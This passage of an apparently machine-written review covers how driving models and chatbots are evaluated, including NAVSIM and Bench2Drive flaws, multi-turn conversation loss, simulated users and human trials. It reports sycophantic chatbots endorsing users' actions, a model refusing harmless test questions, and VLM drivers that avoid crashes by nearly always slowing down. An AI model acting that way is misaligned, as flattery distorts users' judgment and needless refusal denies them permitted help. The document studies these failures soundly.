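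Scores on the first version of NAVSIM have little room left to improve. *EponaX* (2026) reports a score of 92.5, against 94.8 for the human drivers in the recordings. The humans have perfect scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and keeping their distance, and lose points almost entirely on progress. A planner that outscored them would therefore do so by covering more ground, not by driving more safely.

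Small differences in score between the leading models also mean little. *GWMDriveVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the five best earlier methods scored within 0.83 points of each other. Some papers let a model propose several plans and report the one that scores best against the true outcome, which a car on the road could not know. Choosing the best of six plans in this way added 0.90 to 1.34 points, more than the gap between those five methods. For one model, 42% of the gain came from 1.18% of scenes, in which the best and worst plans were within a metre of each other but their scores differed by at least 50 points.

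*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced a second version of NAVSIM because the first always starts from the human driver's position and so misses compounding errors. The new version adds a second stage, in which the model plans again from artificial views of places it might have reached. Comparing models with human drivers is harder on this version because published human scores differ. *SimWAM* gives 90.3 and *EponaX* gives 97.9 for the same set of scenes, so whether a model that scored 94 outperformed the human drivers would depend on which score was used.

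Bench2Drive is a fully closed-loop test with 220 short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Each route presents one difficult situation. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes its two main measures. The success rate is the share of routes that a car finishes in time without a traffic violation. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced by penalties for violations. By April 2026, the best published driving score among six compared models that drive from sensor data was 86.8.

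Closed-loop tests can also be unsound. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that Bench2Drive's standard controller often replaces the model's steering with steering towards the next point on the route. When they stopped this on a ten-route subset, the driving score of UniAD, a well-known planner from 2023, fell from 53 to 20, and it completed no route successfully. The score of VAD, another planner, barely changed. A car that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the route points scored 49. Ten routes are too few for fine comparisons, and newer models score far higher on the full benchmark. But the original scores of UniAD and VAD depended on the controller to different degrees, so they did not compare the models alone. The benchmark's comfort score was also flawed, because across eight models it mostly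 tracked how long the car stood still.

### When the images are damaged or missing

Many newer driving models contain a vision-language model (VLM), which can explain its decisions in words. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025), Xie, Kong and colleagues tested whether such explanations depend on the images. They gave 12 models questions about traffic scenes with clear, damaged or completely black images, and another language model graded the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 75.8 on planning questions with clear images and 73.2 with black ones. On multiple-choice questions about how objects were moving, it was right 59.0% of the time with images and 59.5% without.

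Other models depended far more on the images. Qwen2-VL 72B's score, for example, fell from 49.4 to 5.6 on questions about what would happen next. Part of GPT-4o's success also came from clues in the questions, which often named the camera and the object's position in the picture. Advice such as "keep a safe distance" suits most scenes, and a grader may reward it. When the researchers mentioned the damage to the images in the question, accuracy usually fell, partly because models began to answer that they could not tell, which is often the better answer for a driver.

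Those models date from 2024, and the newer evidence is mixed. In *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026), He, Lu and colleagues removed the images from one VLM-based driving model. Its open-loop error rose by 7.1%, while its score in a closed-loop safety test fell by 14.6%. In one scene with a stationary car ahead, the model slowed down with the images but kept going without them. This suggests that open-loop tests understate how much a driving model depends on images. However, the model drove poorly even with its images intact, crashing in 76.6% of the closed-loop scenarios, compared with 79.3% without them. Severely reducing the resolution of the images lowered the safety score more than removing them did.

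A low crash rate can also come from caution alone. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) had six general-purpose VLMs drive a car from a simple overhead picture of a road. A model that understood the picture should have swapped left and right when the researchers mirrored it. The best model did so in only 13.4% of cases. Yet four of the six models each crashed in only one of 12 runs, and one of those four chose to slow down in 308 of its 310 decisions. In a separate test without a VLM, a car that always slowed down crashed in 3.1% of runs, compared with 37.5% for a scripted controller that had the position of every vehicle.

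The same VLMs could recognize some things in images, since two of them together correctly judged whether there was a hazard ahead in 95.6% of new images. One of the two, Gemma 4, ordered a stop at every step when it received blank images in another simulator. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) proposes a more targeted test, in which researchers erase the object that a model gave as its reason and check whether its planned path changes.

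Cameras on the road are more likely to be dirty or affected by glare than to go blank. Fu and colleagues blurred and darkened the images for several driving models and found that the average NAVSIM score fell by 1.1 to 7.2 points. Snow also changed the ranking of 11 models, reversing the order of 17 of the 55 possible pairs. Training one model on blurred and darkened images reduced the drop in its score from 2.20 points to 0.38 without lowering its score on clear images. This training also helped with motion blur but hardly at all with compression or random noise, so developers still have to guess which kinds of image degradation a car will encounter. Waymo's cars also have lidar and radar, so results for camera-only models may not apply to them.

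### Unfamiliar scenes and new cities

A driving model can fail in an unfamiliar scene even when its sensors work perfectly. For *Fail2Drive* (2026), Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz built 100 pairs of routes in the CARLA simulator. The routes in each pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains a single novelty, such as an animal crossing where a pedestrian normally would. The researchers chose each difference in advance, so they can attribute a drop in performance to it. Across seven learned models, the novelties cut the success rate by 22.8% on average. The success rate of SimLingo, which uses a VLM, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%.

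Some of the failures were extreme. The researchers blocked the road with a wall, in most cases one with a life-size picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest models went from near-perfect scores to zero, including one with lidar, which a printed picture should not fool. A rule-based program with access to the simulator's exact data lost only 1.8% of its success rate across all the novel routes, so they were not impossible to drive. (The researchers had extended this program to cover the new scenes.)

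A new city changes many things at once, so companies usually collect human driving data there and train on it, which is slow and expensive. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (February 2026) tested a way to adapt a driving model without that data. They first trained a policy to imitate human drivers in Boston. They then built a simple simulator of Singapore from its lane map, speed limits and typical traffic density, and placed cars in it with random destinations. Copies of the same policy drove all the cars and improved by trial and error, a method known as self-play. A car gained 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road.

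A car that cares only about those points may drive in ways no human would. The training therefore maximised

expected points − 0.08 × D(π⁰ ‖ π)

where π⁰ is the Boston policy, π is the new one, and D is a measure of how far they differ. D grows when the new policy gives little probability to actions that the Boston policy considers likely. The policy could thus learn to drive on the left in Singapore and still keep much of its human style.

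Wang and colleagues tested the results in 800 nine-second scenarios recorded in Singapore. Success meant reaching the destination in time. Realism measured how closely the cars' movements resembled those of human drivers in the same places.

| Policy | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 19.5% | 0.615 |
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers | 55.5% | 0.701 |
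| Boston imitation, then self-play on the Singapore map | 87.3–94.3% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded human driving, converted to the simulator's actions | 88.3% | 0.806 |

Most of the improvement came from staying on the road, which the Boston policy left in 36.0% of scenarios and the adapted policy in 0.9%. The improvement depended on training with Singapore's map, since the same self-play on Boston's roads helped much less in Singapore. It also helped to start from a policy trained on human driving. Cars trained by self-play from scratch reached nearly every destination but drove less like humans.

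The policy that imitated Singapore drivers had only 3,200 short scenarios to learn from, so its weak result does not show that local recordings are useless. Adding those recordings to self-play modestly improved performance in Wang and colleagues' tests. The policies received the positions of nearby cars and lanes directly and did not have to find them in camera images. Most importantly, every moving vehicle in the main test ran the same policy. A car that has learned to merge among copies of itself may misjudge a real Singapore driver, and Wang and colleagues say that a map cannot capture local driving culture.

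### Generative simulators

CARLA renders its streets with computer graphics, and they look artificial. Other simulators reconstruct a real street from recordings, but the images degrade if the car strays too far from the recorded route. A generative simulator avoids both problems by producing the sensor data with a model trained largely on video.

In February 2026, Waymo introduced a simulator called the Waymo World Model. It is built on Genie 3, which Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos to generate interactive 3D scenes. Waymo trained the model further to produce camera images and matching lidar data. As the simulated car moves, the model generates what its sensors would register, and the driving software responds as it would on the road. Engineers can change the car's actions, rearrange the road and the other vehicles, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples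 include a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac. The model can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what a Waymo car would have sensed.

Waymo argues that closed-loop simulation is critical for events too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a vehicle suddenly cutting across three freeway lanes. It also lets the software learn by trial and error. Waymo says it simulates tens of billions of miles of driving a week. Engineers can replay a real encounter in which the car gave way and test whether it could safely have gone first, though the result depends on what the simulated driver of the other car does.

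### Realism, and what a score leaves out

Waymo calls its simulations hyper-realistic but does not measure their realism in its account of the World Model. A common way to measure realism, which Wang and colleagues also used, is to compare simulated traffic with recordings on features such as speed, acceleration, near-collisions and departures from the road. A simulator scores well if it assigns high probability to what people did in the recordings. This measure does not directly cover signalling, use of the horn or a driver's wave to let someone in.

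Another approach is to run the same situation in reality and in simulation and compare how the driving software behaves. Waabi, a Canadian developer of self-driving trucks, has reported a realism score of 99.7% from such paired tests. A high score is good evidence that the simulated sensors and vehicle physics are accurate, because errors in either would probably make the truck drive differently. But each pair needs a real run, so the score covers only situations that engineers have already encountered or staged. If the simulation replays the other vehicles' recorded movements, engineers also cannot learn from the score how those drivers would have reacted to a different move by the truck. And an average of 99.7% could include large errors in a few scenes.

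The reactions of simulated people are the hardest part to check. In nuPlan's "reactive" mode, each of the other cars sets its acceleration by the old traffic-following rule that Dauner and colleagues tested:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front and s\* a safety margin. The constant a limits acceleration, and δ controls how the car eases off as it nears its target speed. A car that follows this rule brakes for whatever is directly ahead, but it cannot wave, hesitate or speed up to keep another driver out of a gap.

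In Dauner and colleagues' tests, the human driver's own recorded path scored 94 when it was replayed among the other cars' recorded movements. When the other cars followed the rule instead, the same path scored 80, because it no longer fitted the traffic around it. A planner that the researchers had built on that rule scored 92 in the same traffic, but this does not show that it drives better than a person.

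Waymo says that the traffic in its closed-loop simulations "will react naturally" but offers no evidence for this. Its cars have recorded how millions of real drivers and pedestrians respond to them, and an independent check could compare those responses with the simulated ones, especially after the car has done something unusual. Testers of chatbots face a similar problem when they use a language model to play the user.

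Someone also has to think of a rare event before it can be simulated. Engineers choose the scenes in the World Model, and they base some simulations on real incidents. Fleet data includes only events the fleet has already encountered, so engineers have to imagine any others. The simulator could presumably produce a patrol car holding back traffic on a freeway, but an engineer would first have to request that scene and then make the officer drive as a real one would.

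Waymo warns that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over" novel situations. Situations that engineers anticipate can also cause failures. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into construction zones, which are an obvious thing to simulate. It is unclear whether Waymo simulated too few of them or whether the simulated ones were tidier than real ones.

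## Testing dialogue systems in simulated conversations

Developers often test a chatbot the way they test a self-driving car, with software playing the other party. For a chatbot, that software is usually a second language model, called a simulated user. It receives a goal, such as returning a pair of shoes, and writes messages until the conversation ends. This makes the test closed-loop, but as with simulated drivers, the result is useful only if the simulated user behaves enough like a real one.

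### Splitting a request across turns

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested whether chatbots do as well when a user explains a task bit by bit as when the user explains it all at once. They split 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into "shards" that each held one piece of information. The first shard of each instruction gave the overall goal. A simulated user, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, then revealed at most one shard per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation and rewording it. The chatbot could make several attempts, because the conversation ended only when it gave a right answer or the shards ran out.

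The researchers tested 15 models from eight families on six tasks and ran every instruction ten times in each setting. This produced more than 200,000 conversations and cost about $5,000. On average, a model lost 39% of the score it had achieved with complete instructions. Small models and the best models of the time lost similar shares. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest, had these scores out of 100:

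| Task | What the model had to produce | All at once | Across turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | 97.4 | 68.1 |
| Database | A query in the database language SQL | 97.3 | 43.8 |
| Actions | Commands to other software | 97.8 | 36.3 |
| Maths | The answer to a school word problem | 90.2 | 64.3 |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a table | 54.8 | 46.2 |
| Summary | A summary of about 20 documents, with citations | 31.2 | 24.9 |

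Rewording explains little of this drop, since models kept 95.1% of their original scores when the researchers listed all the shards in a single message. Two models that the researchers tested further got worse even when a request came in only two messages. A seventh task, translation, showed no clear loss. In that task, each message added new sentences to translate without changing the translation of earlier ones.

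Laban and colleagues then divided the loss into two parts, aptitude and unreliability. They defined a model's aptitude on an instruction as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, roughly its best case, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, to a gap of about 50 points. They concluded that the loss came mostly from greater unreliability, with lower aptitude playing a smaller part.

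Part of that conclusion follows from the definitions. Four of the six tasks are scored 100 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose a model solves such a task in all ten runs when it has complete instructions, but in only two of ten when the details come gradually. Its aptitude is still 100, because its best runs succeed, but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. The measure would therefore count the whole drop as lost reliability. The aptitude score does show that the model can still solve the task, but that is little help to a user who has only one conversation.

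### Answering too early

The models often proposed a full solution before they had the facts, then relied on that solution in later replies. They also gave too much weight to the first and latest messages. Long replies added to the problem because they contained more assumptions that the model could later confuse with the user's requirements. This confusion resembles the problem in Ortega and colleagues' theory, where a model treats its own output as evidence. The performance of the two reasoning models in the test, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as that of the others, and their replies were on average 33% longer.

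One of the maths problems shows how an early answer can stick. A user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A chatbot that answers at this point will say 3 hours. The user then mentions that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes. That is 8 an hour, so the pile grows by only 12 an hour and the right answer is

60 / (20 − 8) = 5 hours

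A chatbot that starts again from all the facts will find this easily. One that tries to repair its earlier answer might reason that 24 snowballs melt in 3 hours, that replacing them takes 24/20 = 1.2 hours, and that Jay therefore needs 4.2 hours. This answer overlooks the snowballs that melt during the extra 1.2 hours.

Simple remedies helped only in part. Removing the deliberate randomness from GPT-4o's word choice cut its unreliability from 17.8 points to 2.8 when instructions were complete, but left it at around 30 when they came in pieces. A single different word early in a conversation can change the rest of it. Having the user restate every detail in a last message raised GPT-4o's average on four tasks from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below its 93.0 with complete instructions. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users whose chatbot has lost track of the conversation to put all their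 requirements in one message and start a new conversation.

### Lost ability or misread intent

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, offer a different diagnosis. They argue that the models can still do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. In their notation,

P(reply | conversation) = ∑ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

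where the sum covers everything the user might mean. P(reply | intent) reflects how well a model carries out a clear request, and they expect it to stay roughly constant. P(intent | conversation) reflects how well it works out the request, and this is where they locate the fault. On their account, guessing early is a sensible result of training that rewards helpful answers over repeated questions. The simulated users in the earlier experiment also did not correct wrong guesses, and a model may take a user's silence as approval.

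The proposed remedy is a mediator, a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the chatbot to answer. Another model writes a short list of rules to guide the mediator by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. On the four pass-or-fail tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% with complete instructions, 48.5% when the instructions were spread across turns, and 72.6% when the mediator was added. DeepSeek V3.2 in its reasoning mode scored 94.7%, 60.8% and 81.9% under the same three conditions. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem, because a memory tool that retrieved facts from earlier in the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, while the mediator raised it to 73.9%.

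These results support the claim that much of the ability was still there. They fit less well with the argument's further claim that users leave out information that no larger or better-trained model could recover. In these tests, the user has supplied every detail by the end, and the mediator recovers the request from the same conversation. One of the mediator's rules is to gather the facts the user gave and ignore the chatbot's replies, so much of the benefit may come from removing the chatbot's wrong guesses. People who rely on a chatbot also need it to work out what they mean, so that is part of the ability too.

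### Whether newer models still lose track

The drop persisted in models from the second half of 2026, but it varied widely by task. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on 414 of the original code, database, action and maths tasks. The eight models tested, mostly small or inexpensive, averaged 91.7% with complete instructions and 55.4% when the instructions were spread across turns. GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93% on code, but from 95% to 77% on maths and from 94% to 43% on databases.

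The database figure is somewhat suspect. Five of the eight models, including Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, solved either 45 or 46 of the 107 database tasks across turns. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored highest on the action tasks. Such different models are unlikely to have the same weakness to the same degree, so something in the test may be limiting their scores.

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) found a smaller effect in a milder test, in which simulated users held back two batches of details. GPT 5.5's score fell by 3 percentage points in school maths, 4 on databases and 6 in software repair, but by 19 in web search. The software test used 50 tasks, so 6 points is a difference of three tasks. The simulated users introduced new details with stock phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which may have made those details harder to overlook.

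GPT 5.5 had more trouble when the users also revised details and switched to related tasks. After six such changes, its maths score fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. Switching tasks lowered performance the most. On software repair, GPT 5.5 still scored 80%, while the older GPT 5.1 fell from 72% to zero, largely because it ran out of tool calls.

A user's suggestion can cause a model to make errors even after the user withdraws it. In one of Chen and colleagues' problems, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20. The user suggests raising Jairus's pay to $0.90, then drops the idea. The difference in their earnings should be $6, but Luna used the rejected figure and answered $8. Across ten models, 446 of the 748 new errors after a rejected suggestion contained the rejected content. In the four models that the researchers examined most closely, four rejected suggestions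 in a row lowered accuracy by an average of 20.8 points, compared with 8.1 points for four clarifying exchanges.

Training can reduce the problem. Chen and colleagues gave one copy of a model a clean statement of the task and trained another copy, which saw the whole conversation, to give the same answers. Average accuracy across four small models rose from 40.3% to 51.1%, but the models still scored far below what they achieved when given the task in a single message.

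Other work from autumn 2026 also found that the loss in performance depends on both the model and the task. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) found large losses in database and action tasks and small ones in summaries, and the model with the best single-message score did not have the smallest loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that letting models look up documents did not remove the problem, but at least one model kept nearly all its single-message performance.

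Nobody appears to have repeated the original test on the flagship models of late 2026. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of conversation:

- *DailySafe* (2026) tests whether models notice dangers in everyday conversations that include pictures. Merging a conversation into one message raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score from 70.8% to 77.3%. It made almost no difference to Claude Opus 5.5, which scored about 93% either way, and it lowered GPT-6 Sol's score from 92.5% to 89.7%.
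- *UserSWE* (2026) tests coding agents with simulated users. On 50 tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.656 with a clear and correct user but 0.580 with one whose behaviour changed. Claude Opus 5 slipped only from 0.688 to 0.668. Claude Fable 5.1 easily led the top four agents on a separate set of single-turn tasks but finished behind Opus 5 in the conversations.

In at least some settings, the best models no longer lose much performance merely because a conversation has several turns. Their performance can still drop when a user changes course, and single-turn scores are a poor predictor of which model will handle such changes best.

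### Scoring repeated tries

A chatbot that usually handles a request correctly may still be too unreliable for a company to deploy. Yao and colleagues tested customer-service agents for an airline and a shop with τ-bench. The agent talks to a simulated customer and can look up and change records. A program then checks whether the records ended up as they should. To measure reliability, the researchers reported the usual success rate and also pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k tries at the same task.

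If each try succeeds with probability 0.9, independently of the others, then

pass^8 = 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43

An agent that handles nine calls in ten correctly has less than a 50% chance of handling eight in a row correctly. The more familiar measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k tries, so it rises with k and would be almost exactly 1 here. It suits programmers, who can run several candidates and keep one that works, but not customer service, where one mistake can cancel a customer's flight.

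To estimate pass^k, testers run a task n times, count the successes c, and work out what share of the possible sets of k runs contains no failure:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With five successes in six runs, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four are free of failures, so pass^4 is one third.

The 43% figure assumes that every task has the same 90% chance of success. An agent that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth also averages 90%, but its pass^8 is 90% too. Its failures are predictable, so a company could hand that kind of request to a person.

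*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applies this kind of scoring to easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam. The test has 544 questions in 136 groups of four close variants. To pass a group, a model must answer all four variants correctly four times each, so one wrong answer in 16 fails the group. The five best of 18 models got 96–98% of single answers right but passed only 86% of the groups on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed the most groups, 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 points on single answers and by 29.4 points on groups, partly because it refused some harmless questions.

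About half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions that it got right only sometimes. Most of the groups that the leading models failed contained just one troublesome question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and in 8% a model answered the familiar version of a puzzle instead of the reworded one it was given.

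The researchers selected questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so these failure rates do not represent ordinary use. People answered 90.8% of the final set's original questions correctly on one try, which is below the best models' scores, and they did not have to answer correctly 16 times in a row. Each question stands alone, so the test measures consistency without the effects of conversation.

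CAR-bench, from early 2026, brings the two together by testing in-car voice assistants with a simulated driver whose requests may be incomplete or ambiguous. The assistant must work out what the driver wants, by asking or by checking the available information, before it changes the route or the car's settings. Even the strongest reasoning models tested were consistently right on fewer than half of the ambiguous tasks, often because they acted too soon. The early answer about the snowballs had much the same fault, but an in-car assistant may already have acted by the time the driver corrects it.

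Simulated users can also play people with bad intentions. HAICOSYSTEM, an early example from 2024, placed AI agents with tools in simulated settings such as healthcare and finance, and found safety failures in 62% of cases. Newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. The rate also depends heavily on how many scenarios were designed to cause trouble, so it does not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use.

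### How well simulated users stand in for people

Two studies checked simulated users against real people on τ-bench tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared a wide range of simulators, while *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) focused on differences between groups of people. In both, participants played a customer by following written instructions.

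| | Zhou and colleagues | Seshadri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o |
| People | 451, mostly English speakers in the US | About 340, in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria |
| Tasks they did | 165, airline and shop | 18, shop only |
| Simulated users | 31 models | 4 models |
| Success with people | 63.6% | 45.2% (US participants) |
| Success with simulated users | Up to 77.8% | 67.0–75.9%, on all 115 shop tasks |

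The last two figures for Seshadri and colleagues are not directly comparable because they cover different tasks. The researchers ran the whole set five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose the 18 tasks by taking three from each level of success from 0% to 100%. Simulated success on those tasks therefore averages 50% by design, about 5 points above the US participants' result.

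Most of the general-purpose simulators that Zhou and colleagues tested made the agent look better than it did with real people. The simulators tended to supply all the relevant details at once and stay polite when something went wrong, while people were more likely to give only some of the information or lose patience. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% contained polite phrases, compared with 15%. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour made the agent look worse than it did with real people. The researchers attributed this to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions rather than to greater realism.

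The gap in success rates varied between simulators. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks by difficulty and averaged the differences between the success rates of people and simulators. The average difference was 9.6 percentage points for GPT-4o, only slightly more than the 8.1 points between separate groups of people, but 17.2 points for the newer GPT-5.1. A simulator can therefore produce roughly the right overall results while writing quite unlike a customer, and a more capable model does not necessarily simulate people better.

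Seshadri and colleagues found that the same agent scored 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. Many benchmark comparisons are decided by smaller differences. Simulation also underestimated the agent on the hardest tasks, where the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer but succeeded with 30.8% of US participants. On moderately difficult tasks, simulation overestimated the agent, which had a 60% success rate with the simulated customer but only 39.0% with participants.

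Chance probably explains part of the result on the hardest tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task will fail all five selection runs about a third of the time, so some tasks labelled 0% were easier than they looked. The same effect would make some tasks labelled 100% look easier than they are. It does not readily explain the 21-point gap at the 60% level, but that level contains only three tasks.

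The simulator also fitted some groups worse than others. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English, and the average gap from the simulated results was 11.7 points. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the success rate was 39.4% and the average gap was 20.3 points. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the fit was as poor for Indian participants as for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Every group is compared with the same simulated results, so a worse fit partly reflects that the agent served some people less well, which a developer who tested only with simulated users would miss.

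Both studies found that simulated customers were too polite and that the choice of simulator affected the result. One reports mostly inflated scores, while the other found errors in both directions. When Zhou and colleagues told a simulator to behave more like their participants, some features improved but its overall resemblance to people got worse. Seshadri and colleagues, however, reduced the mismatch for some groups by telling the simulator to be less polite. The studies used different agents, tasks and participants, so it is hard to say which of these explains the disagreement.

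Human role-play is also an imperfect standard. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Some of the participants had presumably misread or forgotten part of their instructions. Real customers have no script to misread, so the agents might do somewhat better in real service than they did with these participants.

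The automatic scoring is doubtful too. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants judged that 70.6% of the conversations the program marked as failures were successes, and that 33% of those it marked as successes were failures or only partly successful. Replacing the program with a language model would not solve this, because GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did on human-likeness and willingness to use it again.

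These findings also suggest that the 39% drop may differ with real users, but not whether it would be larger or smaller. The τ-bench simulators mostly gave too much information, whereas the simulated user behind the 39% drop was designed to reveal only one shard at a time. A real person might correct the 3-hour answer at once, which would make the true loss smaller. Laban and colleagues expect it to be larger, because real users also misunderstand, get frustrated and sometimes never mention the missing detail. Settling this requires real conversations, but not necessarily many. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

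## Experiments with human participants

Testing chatbots on people is slower and more expensive than testing them on simulated users, but it can show how chatbots affect people. A randomised trial assigns each participant a system by chance instead of letting them choose, so if the groups then differ by more than luck would explain, the system is probably the cause.

### Medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having a medical problem at home. In one of the ten scenarios, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do on a five-point scale, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action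 for each, and four other doctors had listed the relevant conditions.

Each participant was randomly assigned to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. People in the control group could use any help they would normally use at home, and most relied on internet searches or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models identified at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as these people did, but its odds of identifying a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it did so a little under half the time.

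The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of the conversations, and a sample of 30 transcripts suggests that this was because users left out information. In 16 of them, the user's first message lacked important details, and only seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later.

Even more information was lost between the models' replies and the users' final answers. The models had mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, but only about a third of the final answers included one. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that users then listed, 38.7% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. The models' advice could also be inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was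 told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

All three models date from 2024 and have since been replaced. A model that asks more questions might elicit the symptoms users left out, and users might miss less of the advice if the model gave a clearer recommendation. Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap between how models perform alone and how they perform with users. The participants were also not ill, and a frightened patient might describe symptoms more fully or less clearly.

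The trial's scores will probably become outdated sooner than its warning about testing models without human participants. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on medical exam questions while its users scored below 20% on scenarios about the same conditions. Simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, more often than people did, and their scores on individual scenarios did not predict people's scores.

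### Advice that takes the user's side

Many people also ask chatbots about quarrels with friends or partners, where there is seldom a right answer to check against. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the US to test how such endorsement affects people.

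In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a dispute in which an online community had judged them to be in the wrong. They read either a sycophantic reply that approved of their behaviour or one that agreed with the community. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. Everyone then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The table gives the effect of the sycophantic version on each rating.

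| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

Neither the tone nor the label significantly affected these ratings, so telling users they are talking to an AI is unlikely to protect them. Participants also trusted the sycophantic versions more and were more willing to use them again, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep offering them.

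The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment. Cheng and colleagues also measured what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised. In the imagined disputes, the alternative reply took the other side, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more doubtful rather than from flattery.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing sycophantic chatbots with neutral ones that presented several perspectives. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so the two results do not contradict each other, but this experiment suggests that flattery alone may have less effect than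 the table implies.

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used none. At the end, the sycophantic group rated its satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for the neutral group. Researchers often express such a difference as

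d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

Here d was 0.20, which means that if you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the neutral chatbot would be more satisfied about 56% of the time.

The sycophantic chatbot also brought people closer to preferring AI to friends and family for advice (d = 0.19). This shift appeared early and held steady. The trial found no significant effect on time spent with others, feeling understood by them or intellectual humility. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

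### Weeks of chatbot use

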